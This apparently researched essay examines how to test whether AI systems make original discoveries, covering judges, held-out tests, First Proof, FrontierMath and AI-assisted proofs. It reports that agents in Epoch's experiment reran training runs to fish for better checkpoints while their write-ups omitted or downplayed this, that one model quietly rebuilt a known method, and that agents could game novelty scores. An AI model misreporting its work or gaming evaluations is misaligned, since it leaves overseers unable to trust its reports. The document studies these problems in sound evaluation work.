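Replacing a model with a newer one can also lower a result's scores. Suppose an AI system finds a surprising proof this year, and next year's models are trained on it. A new judge will then rate the method as fairly obvious because of hindsight bias from its training data, and a new generator will propose the method often. Both 1 − *p* and 1 − *v* will fall, even though nobody has learned anything new about how the proof was found.

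An evaluator can keep the judge fixed by choosing a model whose weights anyone can download and publishing it with the exact prompt and settings. The owner of a commercial judge, by contrast, can alter or withdraw it. Beaty and colleagues released a downloadable judge, AGC-Judge, which they trained on 48,299 ratings by three commercial models after correcting for differences in how severely those models rated. Its scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the corrected ratings on answers held out of training, and 0.83 on three new benchmarks.

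Freezing a judge's weights is not enough to make its answers repeatable. Lu and colleagues' judge gave contradictory answers even though the model had not changed. Xu and colleagues had a similar problem when measuring how much information their task descriptions contained. The probabilities that very large models assign to a text can vary with the computer they run on, so the team used three small models that gave reproducible numbers. Judges that write out a verdict need similar precautions, such as averaging many runs.

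A frozen judge passes the first test of stability because the evaluator fixes it in advance, which removes one cause of unwarranted changes in the verdict. But it will also repeat its mistakes consistently. AGC-Judge was trained to predict other language models' judgments, so it may have inherited their shared errors. A frozen judge also has no information about work published after its training, so it could mistake an idea from last month's journals for a new one unless the evaluator supplies the recent literature separately.

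Developers may also train their systems to score well with an automated judge. Bhushan and colleagues recommend using their P-novelty score to reward agents for trying new approaches, which may well make the agents better at research. But once an agent has been trained on a score, a high score is no longer good evidence of novelty. Irrelevant solutions already get the highest H-novelty scores, so an agent trained on H-novelty could easily score well by producing them. Evaluators would need to keep the judge they use for testing separate from any that developers use for training, which is difficult if anyone can download the testing judge.

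## Can an AI be tested on discoveries it has not seen?

An automatic judge has to estimate how original an idea is, and its estimate can change with the model, the prompt or the date. Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by using a held-out discovery. They choose a result that people have already found, keep it from the AI system, pose the problem it solved, and compare the system's answer with the human one. Because they choose the human answer before the system starts, they can't invent a standard afterwards to fit its output. If the system had no access to the original result, finding it again is P-novel (new to the system), however many people already know it.

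*ResearchGym* (2026) is a simple example. It uses five papers that leading machine learning conferences had selected for special presentation. It keeps each paper's data, scoring code and earlier methods but removes the method the paper proposed, and an agent then has to beat the earlier methods. An agent running on GPT-5 did this in only 1 of 15 attempts, by 11.5 per cent. GPT-5 is now well behind the best models, so the result is weak evidence of current ability. The design also works only if the model has not read the paper in training, since it could otherwise recall the removed method.

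### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more demanding test, InnovationEval, by the research group Epoch AI. The held-out discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a language-model training method that neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO to fix a weakness in how models learn by trial and error. The usual methods give a model a single number for each attempt. If its program crashes, the number shows that the attempt failed but not which line was at fault, even though there is often an error message that would help. SDPO uses the model as its own teacher by showing it this feedback and training it on how its predictions change.

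Epoch asked each agent to develop a new training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, run experiments and analyse the results itself. Epoch expressed any improvement over the existing technique as a share of SDPO's improvement over it. For example, if the existing technique scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a new method that scored 51.5 would have achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's gain.

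On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. The share fell to 15 per cent when Epoch compared scores at similar training times and excluded gains outside the task's scope. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Fixing the human answer in advance did not settle how to count training time or out-of-scope gains, and those choices more than halved Sol's score. Both of Sol's figures are far below SDPO's gain, so the choices don't change the conclusion here, but they could with a stronger model.

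Even 15 per cent probably overstates how much Sol invented, since its improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods it had access to. A performance score measures usefulness, and an agent can raise it with old ideas. Epoch's researchers had to read the agents' work to find out where the gain came from.

The agents' write-ups were unreliable. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look better by chance. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points above the true value. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups also described at length mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work that the agents' reasoning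 had drawn on. An LLM judge that read only the write-ups could easily have rated them highly for novelty.

### Why a held-out discovery expires

Before Epoch finished writing up the experiment, companies released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't mention the method in its account of its work, but it had searched for "SDPO" in the code that Epoch supplied. Someone who compared only the scores would have concluded that OpenAI's models had become more inventive, but Astra more likely reproduced a method from its training data.

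Every held-out discovery stops being a test of unseen discoveries once models train on text that contains it. Evaluators then need another discovery, which may be harder or easier, so they can't directly compare a new model's score on it with an old model's score on the previous one. They can test both models on the new discovery if the old model's developer still offers it, because a model's training data does not grow after its release.

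An expired test is still useful as a control. Claude Fable 5.1, which also seemed to know SDPO, tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the original paper. None of these models fully matched SDPO's published score, even with the method memorised or the paper supplied. So the fact that GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 fell short without the paper doesn't show that they lacked only the idea. They might have had it and still failed to make it work. If a model achieves 60 per cent of the human gain with the paper and 15 per cent without it, the 45-point difference is a better measure of how much the missing idea mattered than the 85-point shortfall from the full human gain.

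Another way to keep a test from expiring is to use an old discovery and a model trained only on text from before it. Demis Hassabis has proposed the best-known version, often called the Einstein test. Developers would train a model on text up to 1911 and test whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Because the model would never be trained on later text, evaluators could reuse the question for years. Epoch's experiment follows the same principle, but with a gap of months instead of a century.

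The training cut-off date determines how much of the discovery the model must make itself. Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and the equivalence principle, which links gravity with acceleration, in 1907. A model trained on everything up to 1911 could read both, so it would have to complete general relativity but not come up with the idea that started it. A 1904 cut-off would test for more of his insight, but would also require the model to do in one step what took Einstein ten years.

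If a model trained only on text from before 1911 failed to discover general relativity, the failure would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from that period than companies now use for training, so the model would probably reason much worse than current ones for reasons unrelated to insight. A success might not show insight either, because later prefaces, footnotes and misdated scans can introduce modern knowledge into an old collection. Examiners can also introduce it through their questions, since they know which old experiments turned out to matter. Asking the model to explain the drift in Mercury's orbit, for example, directs it to one of the few anomalies that general relativity resolves.

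### Two unpublished papers

Unpublished work makes contamination much easier to rule out, because the answer is neither in the training data nor on the web. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took research questions from two papers that had been submitted to the machine learning conference NeurIPS but were not yet public. In this design, which they call a "shadow evaluation", an agent tries to answer the same question as the original study. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect changes in the character of the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables.

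The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, including a one-day extension, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and graded the agents' papers on a six-point, conference-style scale. The persona paper scored 2, a rejection, and the paper on changing data scored 1, a strong rejection.

The graders objected to poorly justified data and experiments, the lack of a new contribution, and unclear prose. In the study of changing data, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and argued that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". The instructions may have contributed, since they required the agent to produce a paper and did not let it report having no result.

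Both graders nevertheless found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents' problems came later. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. Both relied on small, artificial or hand-picked data, and both left more than half their budget for model use unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.

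This evidence points to poor judgement about ideas more than to an inability to have them. But Kirgis and colleagues, who all had the same logs available, disagree about what to call the failure. Some see a lack of creativity, while others see faulty reasoning or "epistemic lock-in", which means getting stuck in a view.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the same questions with their own methods, which they might have preferred. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two members of the team acknowledge that their well-known position in the debate about AI systems improving themselves could have influenced the study. They recruited collaborators with other views and published the logs. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software also produced no new contribution, so the failures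 weren't limited to one model.

The team could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had restricted its abilities in frontier AI research. That restriction may also have lowered Fable 5's score in Epoch's experiment.

### First Proof

In mathematics, experts can check whether a proof is correct even if it is very different from the human proof. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten questions from their own research whose answers they had not published, and gave the public a week in February 2026 to try them. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that AI systems collectively solved at least six, but that some solutions were nearly impossible to check.

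The rules of this round barred mathematical help from people, but nobody could enforce them. The Stack reports that OpenAI thought its unreleased model might have solved five problems, but that researchers had prompted the model during the work and kept no clear transcripts. Some other entries seemed to come from week-long dialogues that mathematicians had checked, according to an article quoted in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*. Nature notes that nobody could independently confirm that the systems had worked without help. Their autonomy, meaning the share of the ideas that came from the AI, is therefore unknown.

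For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the systems themselves. Each system received ten new problems and had 24 hours to return its answers without further contact. The people who contributed the problems had kept their proofs, each at most eight pages long, off the internet, and had recorded in advance what was new in the proof, how it worked and how hard the problem was. Thirty specialists graded the answers without knowing which system had written them.

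The organisers had first tried candidate problems on several strong models and dropped two for which the models found a short route through the literature. Those models solved none of the final ten, so the set is harder for AI than a random sample of such problems would be. The editors' decisions give these totals, where a pass means at most minor revisions:

| System | Answers that passed | Cost |
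|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil returned only nine answers because of a technical fault. Together the systems solved seven of the ten problems. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes the systems as useful but deeply flawed assistants. On a metric geometry problem that no system solved, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that would have settled it immediately, but the paper it named contains no such theorem.

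A solution passed if its mathematics was essentially correct, and the passing solutions varied greatly in originality. Richard Schwartz's problem was a variant of his published theorem about how short a strip of paper can be and still be twisted into a Möbius band. Schwartz wrote beforehand that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. He added that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own.

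Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting his earlier proof. ProofCouncil followed it line by line in places and kept his terminology and labels for points, without citing him. Keeping the answer unpublished could not prevent this, because the main idea was already in print. It still took skill to recognise that the old proof was relevant and translate it to a different kind of map. But Schwartz's advance statement makes it clear that this is the easier route, so nobody has to argue about that after seeing the result.

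The strongest evidence of originality came from a problem about an equation for heat flow with random noise. Its contributors had needed four to five weeks to solve it, and they wrote before the test that one of the equation's terms was too irregular for the classical methods. ProofCouncil found a way to control that term and then completed the proof by a classical route. Its argument differed from the human one and proved a stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless. The contributors' informed doubt about that route suggests a low *v* in Simonton's formula, where *v* is the solver's prior knowledge that an idea will work, although their statement records the experts' knowledge and not the system's.

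### Does failure show a lack of insight?

Human discoverers are an unfair standard for a model's single attempt, because evaluators choose a problem only after the discoverers have solved it. Many equally capable people may have worked on similar problems and found nothing. Suppose one capable team in 20 would have discovered SDPO from the same starting point. A model as inventive as those 20 teams would then fail 95 per cent of the time. Its chance of failing every test would fall below 5 per cent only after 59 discoveries of this difficulty (0.95^59 ≈ 0.048), whereas Epoch tested two models on one discovery.

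To treat people and machines alike, evaluators would need to give the same problem and comparable resources to human researchers who don't know the answer, and see how often they find it. Estimates of difficulty are a weaker substitute. Finding the example for one First Proof problem took its contributors several days, but a referee thought an expert who knew certain papers could do it in hours.

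A failure is more informative when the evaluator can tell which part of the research process went wrong. A model that can't make a method work even when given the paper has a problem with execution, while one that proposes the human idea but drops it after a bad experiment has a problem with judgement. The failure suggests that a model lacks the relevant insight only if it can carry out the method when told about it but, over many attempts, never proposes it or anything as good.

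### How should a different answer count?

A system may also miss the human idea and find something equally good. One First Proof problem was to find the values of *p* for which a weighted sum of random 0s and 1s, each equal to 1 with probability *p*, reaches its average with probability at least *p*. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov had proved the inequality for every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting it to a well-known conjecture in combinatorics, and they called this connection the main novelty of their argument.

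ProofCouncil missed the connection. It proved the inequality for *p* = 1/*k*, where *k* is any positive whole number, and for *p* = 2/*k* when *k* is at least 6. The second family appears to be new. Neither result contains the other, since the human result covers every value in a tiny interval and the AI result covers scattered values, some of them much larger. All three referees recommended only minor revisions. The same answer would have failed if the criterion had been "finds the contributors' central idea".

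Requiring the same idea is therefore too strict for a test of research ability, though it may suit a test of whether a system can make one particular conceptual step. A test can instead set conditions that any good answer must meet. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for machine learning with 140 tasks in 12 areas. An agent has to improve one component of a learning system and show that the improvement also holds in other settings and at other scales. This makes it harder to pass by adjusting a few numbers until one benchmark score rises.

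Lyu and colleagues found in May 2026 that agents were far from reliably beating methods designed by people, and that they found tuning easier than inventing methods. They attribute this partly to poor planning and testing of new methods, which fits the results of the shadow evaluations. Under performance conditions, a different answer can earn full credit, but old ideas also earn credit, as Sol's score in Epoch's test illustrates. An evaluator therefore has to check separately whether an idea is new.

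### How much does the question give away?

A correct answer can overstate an AI's ability to make discoveries, because the question may contain part of the discovery. Schwartz's problem asked for a proof that the limiting value is √3, so the systems didn't have to find the number. The clearest example is a First Proof problem by Sucharit Sarkar, which defined a geometric object and asked whether it is contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point. Its contributors said that the definition was the novel part, and that the object's properties were fairly easy to work out once one understood it. All four systems found a counterexample, but the question had supplied the definition. Abouzaid and colleagues acknowledge that they have no concrete proposals for testing whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

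An evaluator can measure how much hints help by posing the same problem in several versions. One might state only the goal, another might add which field to look in, and a third might supply the key definition. If a system succeeds only with the third, the evaluator should credit it with using the definition, not with inventing it. Comparing the system's success rates with people's on the same versions would also show whether it depends on hints more than they do.

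The hint that an answer exists is harder to remove. Sarkar and his colleagues spent two or three hours trying to prove that their object had a stronger version of a property they had already established, then looked for a counterexample and found one at once. Researchers often abandon a good approach because they don't know whether it will work, but a system that knows it is taking a held-out test can infer that somebody has succeeded. Unsolved problems give no such assurance. In a held-out test, evaluators could weaken the inference by mixing in false statements and questions with no known answer, and by accepting "no result" as a response.

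## Does solving an open problem show insight?

Open problems avoid this difficulty, because nobody knows whether an answer exists. Critics also can't change the goal afterwards, because the problem was stated before anyone knew who would solve it or how. A model can't have memorised the solution unless it was already in the literature, unnoticed, as with some of the Erdős problems. People can check a proof without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote it.

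Experts' past failures to solve a problem are also evidence that a solution is original. If 200 capable mathematicians each tried a problem independently, each with a 1.5 per cent chance of solving it, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one succeeded (1 − 0.985²⁰⁰). If all 200 failed, each mathematician's chance was probably lower than 1.5 per cent, which corresponds to a low *p* in Simonton's formula. Real attempts are less informative because they aren't independent. Academics spent decades trying to prove the Jacobian conjecture, according to a New Scientist article that Human Progress reposted, and people looking for a proof can easily miss a counterexample.

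### Grading importance before anyone has an answer

Epoch AI built a benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, on these advantages. Its pilot, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* introduced, consisted of problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. By the end of July 2026 it had 50 problems. Mathematicians propose them, and an editorial board of three, Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, reviews their importance. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four tiers:

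| Tier | What a problem needs |
|---|---|
| Moderately Interesting | It is at least ten years old, two independent teams have worked on it, and it connects to broader questions |
| Solid Result | Solving it would match the typical work that a strong specialist would be pleased to produce |
| Major Advance | The median person in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and probably learn the outline of the solution |
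| Breakthrough | The median mathematician in any area would want to know about it |

When more than one tier seemed plausible, Epoch chose the lower one to avoid downgrading a problem after someone had solved it.

A custom program checks each proposed solution, so the benchmark favours problems that ask for a specific object or algorithm. Epoch estimates that 10 to 40 per cent of the problems have no solution of the kind requested. A model's failure on any one problem is therefore weak evidence that it lacks ideas.

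The first success came from Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who had earlier mistaken a known Erdős result for a new one. GPT-5.4 Pro gave them a solution to a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019. Brian had placed it in the lowest tier, and he and Larson had tried several times to solve it and failed, according to the announcement that Human Progress reposted. But Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and another version of GPT-5.4 could also solve it at least some of the time. The solution was improbable for two specialists but fairly probable for several models, so its originality depends on whose probability *p* the evaluator uses.

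On 31 July 2026 Epoch AI removed this problem because, "in hindsight", it was not notable enough. The conjecture dates from 2019, so it fails the ten-year requirement, but its date was known before any model solved it. Either Epoch overlooked its own rule or wrote it later. In both cases the grade changed after the solution, which grading in advance was supposed to prevent.

Even a reliable grade would describe the problem, not the idea that solves it. In his commentary for Epoch AI, Litt points out that problems about breaking a record can only really be assessed in retrospect, once it is clear whether the model did something new or just used more computing power. Three results from 2026 show how much the ideas behind famous solutions can differ.

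### The Jacobian counterexample

Alpöge's counterexample takes up 216 characters. It turns three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* into three others:

- first output: (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- second output: *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- third output: 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The Jacobian determinant of this map is −2 everywhere, so if the conjecture were true, the map would have an inverse. But the map sends both (0, 2, −16) and (1, −1, 5) to (0, 2, 0), so it has no inverse. A reader can check those two values by hand, and a computer can check the determinant in seconds.

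People supplied the question. Stephen Smale put it on his 1998 list of 18 problems for the next century, and Akhil Mathew suggested it to Alpöge. Ramos and colleagues note that the announcement credits Claude Fable with work leading to the map. This credit does not show how far Alpöge steered the model, or which of them chose what kind of map to look for.

Mathematicians mostly praised the size of the problem. Saha was ranking conjectures when he called this one probably the biggest. Tao was talking about the example itself when he used the phrase "massive miracle", but he was expressing surprise that such a map exists and didn't identify the thought that led to it.

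### The unit distance disproof

The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture required a longer argument. A row of *n* points can have *n* − 1 pairs exactly one unit apart, and a square grid can have nearly 2*n*. Erdős found that rescaling the grid so that a very common distance becomes the unit gives about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs, for some constant *c*. The term *c*/log log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, meaning that for any fixed δ > 0, the number of pairs is below *n*^(1+δ) once *n* is large enough.

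No single arrangement of points can refute the conjecture, because it is about what happens as *n* grows without limit. As *Counterexample Machines* describes, OpenAI's model had to produce an infinite family of arrangements and prove that the number of unit distances in them grows like *n* raised to a fixed exponent greater than 1.

Erdős posed the question, and Epoch AI counts the solution among AI's autonomous contributions to mathematics. Bloom says the disproof added deep results from class field theory, a branch of number theory, to the tools that combinatorialists use. He considers it an example of combining existing ideas, and finds immense value in such connections.

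Bloom compares mathematical knowledge to a set of points with gaps between them, contained in a convex hull (the smallest shape without dents that holds all the points). He thinks AI has been very good at filling gaps inside the hull by connecting specialised fields, and asks whether it can push the boundary outwards with new techniques. This is close to Boden's distinction between combining ideas and transforming a conceptual space. Both are hard to apply because judges must decide whether a method is new or a combination of old techniques, and nearly every new technique has some old parts.

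### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function have real part ½, apart from some well-understood exceptions. These zeros control how far the number of primes departs from a smooth estimate. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. According to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, the proof consisted of 175,187 Lean files, about 17 million lines.

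The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof within a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which was part of the Mathlib library. Dozens of people compiled the files, two programs confirmed that the theorem proved was the one in the library, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Comparing the statements prevents the error that undermined AViD, where Lean accepted files that did not express the original theorems. One of the checkers is itself formally verified. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner describes building it after AI models had become very good at finding bugs in the older checkers.

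The argument derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used for an analogous problem. In its simplest form, the method shows that an equation has few solutions. Suppose the equation has *N* solutions, and one can construct a non-zero polynomial of degree *D* that has a zero of multiplicity *m* at each of them. The polynomial has at most *D* zeros, counting repetitions, so *N* × *m* ≤ *D*, and *N* is at most *D*/*m*. A higher multiplicity gives a better bound. Mathematicians usually get multiplicity by using derivatives, but nobody had a good equivalent of derivatives for whole numbers.

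*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude got around this. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas from a simpler setting, and he guided the work to the corresponding situation for primes. That led them to chains of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another, and each lift in the chain imitates some multiplicity. For a sum over primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of length √*X*, which would mean 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge says there were tens of such moments, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

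*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* outlines the rest. The chains give an upper limit on a certain sum over primes. A zero with a real part above ½ would push the sum over that limit, so no such zero exists. A symmetry of the zeta function then rules out nontrivial zeros with a real part below ½.

So Alpöge chose the direction, and Claude supplied many of the ideas and the technical mastery to carry them out. Credit is harder to assign because there was also a third contributor. The timeline Mowshowitz summarises begins on 6 October with a determinant argument that OpenAI had announced, and ends on 16 November.

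The first version's length is a poor guide to the depth of its idea. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. A more readable edition has 300,000 lines. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the written version is 60,000 pages long and that Alpöge later called his earlier figure of over 250,000 a joke. Alpöge bets that most of the written version is unnecessary.

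Outside mathematicians have found it easier to judge the achievement than the ideas behind it. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", after a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that experts first took for a mistake. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The most detailed praise of Claude's ideas comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. He is also the person who watched Claude produce them, so his testimony is the best available, but other mathematicians cannot confirm it until they can follow the argument.

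The proof does counter one complaint about open problems, that AI companies announce successes on whichever famous problems suit their models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus still expected a solution around 2035. Their forecast is good evidence that the result was unexpected, but it isn't an estimate of Simonton's *v*, because they were predicting when someone would prove the theorem, not whether long chains of theta lifts would work.

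### Separating significance from autonomy

"AI solved the problem" can refer to a trivial question that a system answered alone or to a great one on which it helped. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) propose reporting the two things separately, somewhat as carmakers use standard levels for self-driving. They graded Google DeepMind's own results like this:

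| Level | Primarily human | Human–AI collaboration | Essentially autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: negligible novelty | | | Erdős problems 652, 654 and 1040 |
| 1: minor novelty | | | Erdős problem 1051 |
| 2: publishable research | Complexity bounds; arithmetic volumes | Generalised problem 1051; independence polynomials | Eigenweights |
| 3: major advance | | | |
| 4: landmark breakthrough | | | |

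Three of the four Erdős solutions are at the bottom of the scale even though the problems had been open for decades, which is a reason not to count every solution to an open problem as a discovery. The two highest levels were empty when the study appeared in early 2026. The Riemann proof would presumably now belong in the bottom row, under collaboration.

The eigenweights paper is the strongest case of an AI contributing an idea. Eigenweights are constants in a formula from arithmetic geometry. Tony Feng and two colleagues had calculated some of them but did not know how to find them all. They first tested models on one family of eigenweights they had already worked out. When a model eventually solved it, they preferred its solution to their own and put it in their paper. They then gave Aletheia, DeepMind's mathematics agent, the general question. Without human intervention, it found an elegant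 solution that used algebraic combinatorics in a way unfamiliar to them. The people who knew the problem best had not thought of this approach, which is better evidence of originality than how long the problem had been open.

Feng and colleagues describe the vertical scale as mathematical significance, but they define its lowest levels by novelty. A clever new argument about an unimportant question and a routine argument about an important one could therefore both get a 1 or a 2, so a low level doesn't show whether a result involved insight. The team also assigned the levels itself, after seeing the results.

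For the horizontal scale, Feng and colleagues propose "human–AI interaction cards" that document how people and the AI worked together on a result. They also published their prompts and the system's outputs. Such a record lets others check a claim of autonomy. Several First Proof entries were impossible to interpret because they lacked one.

Even a complete record may not settle who had the idea. In August 2026 Epoch had to rule on a solution to a problem in its benchmark, the inverse Galois problem for M₂₃. One of the people who solved it said it would probably be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning. Epoch's rule was to credit AI only if AI had unambiguously contributed the core ideas, so it marked the problem as solved by humans. The next day it provisionally credited AI with solving another problem, a Hadamard matrix of order 668, based on a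 report that credited three people and Claude.

In September, Epoch introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI. It suggests counting these as AI solutions in analyses that need a yes-or-no answer. A collaboration that counted as human in August could therefore count as AI a month later, without any new evidence about it. The new label is more informative, but a yes-or-no classification still depends on where Epoch sets the threshold.

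### Ten criteria for autonomous discovery

All three famous results answered questions that people had asked. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, a paper from April, set a higher standard for an AI that explores mathematics on its own. In shortened form, their criteria are:

1. The agent works in an open-ended mathematical language that can express new theorems, proofs and concepts.
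2. It produces proofs that others can verify.
3. It can tell whether a theorem is new, meaning not easy to prove from what it already knows.
4. It proposes new theorems and proves them.
5. It proposes new definitions of functions, data types and concepts.
6. It selects a few of its proposals as especially interesting, and these are its discoveries.
7. It gives reasons for the selection.
8. It can produce a research programme as well as a proof.
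9. Independent criteria, including human evaluation, support its choice of discoveries.
10. When it adds its discoveries to its knowledge and starts again, it keeps making new ones.

The first criterion requires only that the agent can go beyond its starting knowledge, so it concerns P-novelty. Under the third, a theorem that nobody has written down doesn't count as new if it has a short proof from known results. This excludes the endless trivial statements that a program can generate. The seventh allows for a numerical reason, such as how much a new theorem shortens the proofs of other theorems. This is one of the few proposals for measuring whether an idea is useful to mathematics without asking a mathematician.

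These criteria apply to agents, and a single result can't satisfy most of them. The Jacobian map is easy to verify, but it provides no evidence that Claude Fable 5 can choose its own questions or form concepts. An evaluator who required all ten criteria would also have to deny that many mathematicians make discoveries, because they spend successful careers proving other people's conjectures and never introduce an important definition.

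Barkeshli and colleagues had AI models rate several existing systems on the list, and the raters disagreed. One system was AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind built to improve programs by repeatedly changing them and keeping the best. When asked whether AlphaEvolve proposes new definitions, one rater answered no, another yes, and a third partly. The wording of the criterion may explain the disagreement. Every program AlphaEvolve writes defines a function, so on a literal reading it always meets the criterion. But if a definition has to introduce a concept that mathematicians could reuse, most of these programs don't qualify. The list sets the questions in advance but doesn't specify what counts as a yes, so independent judges can't be relied on to agree.

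### Can a search produce an insight?

The most common objection to crediting AI with insight is that a system that tries enough things will eventually find something. *Counterexample Machines* gives a version of this objection, arguing that models are unusually well suited to finding counterexamples because they can keep proposing and discarding candidates, and a single example is enough to refute a general statement. Proving a general statement, by contrast, takes a long chain of new lemmas that must hold everywhere.

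An exhaustive search for the Jacobian map would involve too many candidates for any computer to check. The map's three formulas have degrees 7, 6 and 4, and polynomials of these degrees in three variables have 120, 84 and 35 possible terms, or 239 in all. The largest coefficient in the map is 12. If each of the 239 coefficients can be any whole number from −12 to 12, there are 25²³⁹ candidates, or about 10³³⁴.

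But the map has a hidden pattern. If *x* has weight −1, *y* has weight 1 and *z* has weight 2, and the weight of a term is the sum of the weights of its factors, then every term has weight 2 in the first formula, 1 in the second and −1 in the third. Only 20 of the 239 possible terms fit this pattern, which leaves about 10²⁸ candidates. That is still too many to try one at a time, but requiring the determinant to be constant turns the search into a system of equations in 20 unknowns, which is far more manageable.

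So blind search could not have found the map, and whoever restricted the search contributed most to finding it. If Claude looked for maps with this symmetry because it understood why they were promising, it had an idea in the ordinary sense. If Alpöge suggested the symmetry, the idea was his. Claude might also have modified known examples from the literature. The finished map is the same in every case, so distinguishing them requires a record of the process.

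The Riemann proof is harder to dismiss as a search for an example because it proves a general statement. In his commentary for Epoch's July launch, Romik predicted that for at least a year AI's breakthrough proofs would be fairly short and would mostly produce counterexamples or rare objects, but this prediction failed within four months. Search may still have played a large part, because a model can try many approaches to each lemma and use Lean to reject the failures. But people also try many approaches and discard most of them, so it would be unequal treatment to hold this against machines alone.

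### Is a proof enough without understanding?

Another objection is that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of mathematics, which is understanding. Twenty-five Fields Medal winners argued this in September 2026 in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration by Tao and others. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but also said that AI companies harm mathematics by pursuing famous problems as a benchmark.

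Solving an open problem used to be a good sign of insight. De Toffoli and Duede explain in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that, for most of history, one could not prove a new theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. Other mathematicians could then learn those ideas from the proof and use them elsewhere. A formal proof can establish a theorem without passing on any ideas, and De Toffoli and Duede want mathematicians to reconsider whether formal proof should be the ideal.

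The state of the human-readable versions supports their description. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein had a 265-page working guide, written with Claude and two other AI systems. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen assumptions in classical terms and proves none of them outright. The Lean files contain a complete proof, but translating it into something a number theorist can learn from is a separate job.

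In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao argues that mathematicians should put less emphasis on being the first to solve a problem and more on explaining, refereeing and simplifying. He hopes that each result will eventually be "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

These arguments are convincing about what mathematicians should want from a proof, but they don't show that the AI lacked insight. The complaint is that readers haven't gained understanding, whereas a test of research ability is meant to measure the solver's understanding. A person can also understand a result without passing that understanding on to readers. Few people conclude that Srinivasa Ramanujan had no insight, though he filled notebooks with formulas and gave few proofs, and later mathematicians spent decades working out why the formulas were true.

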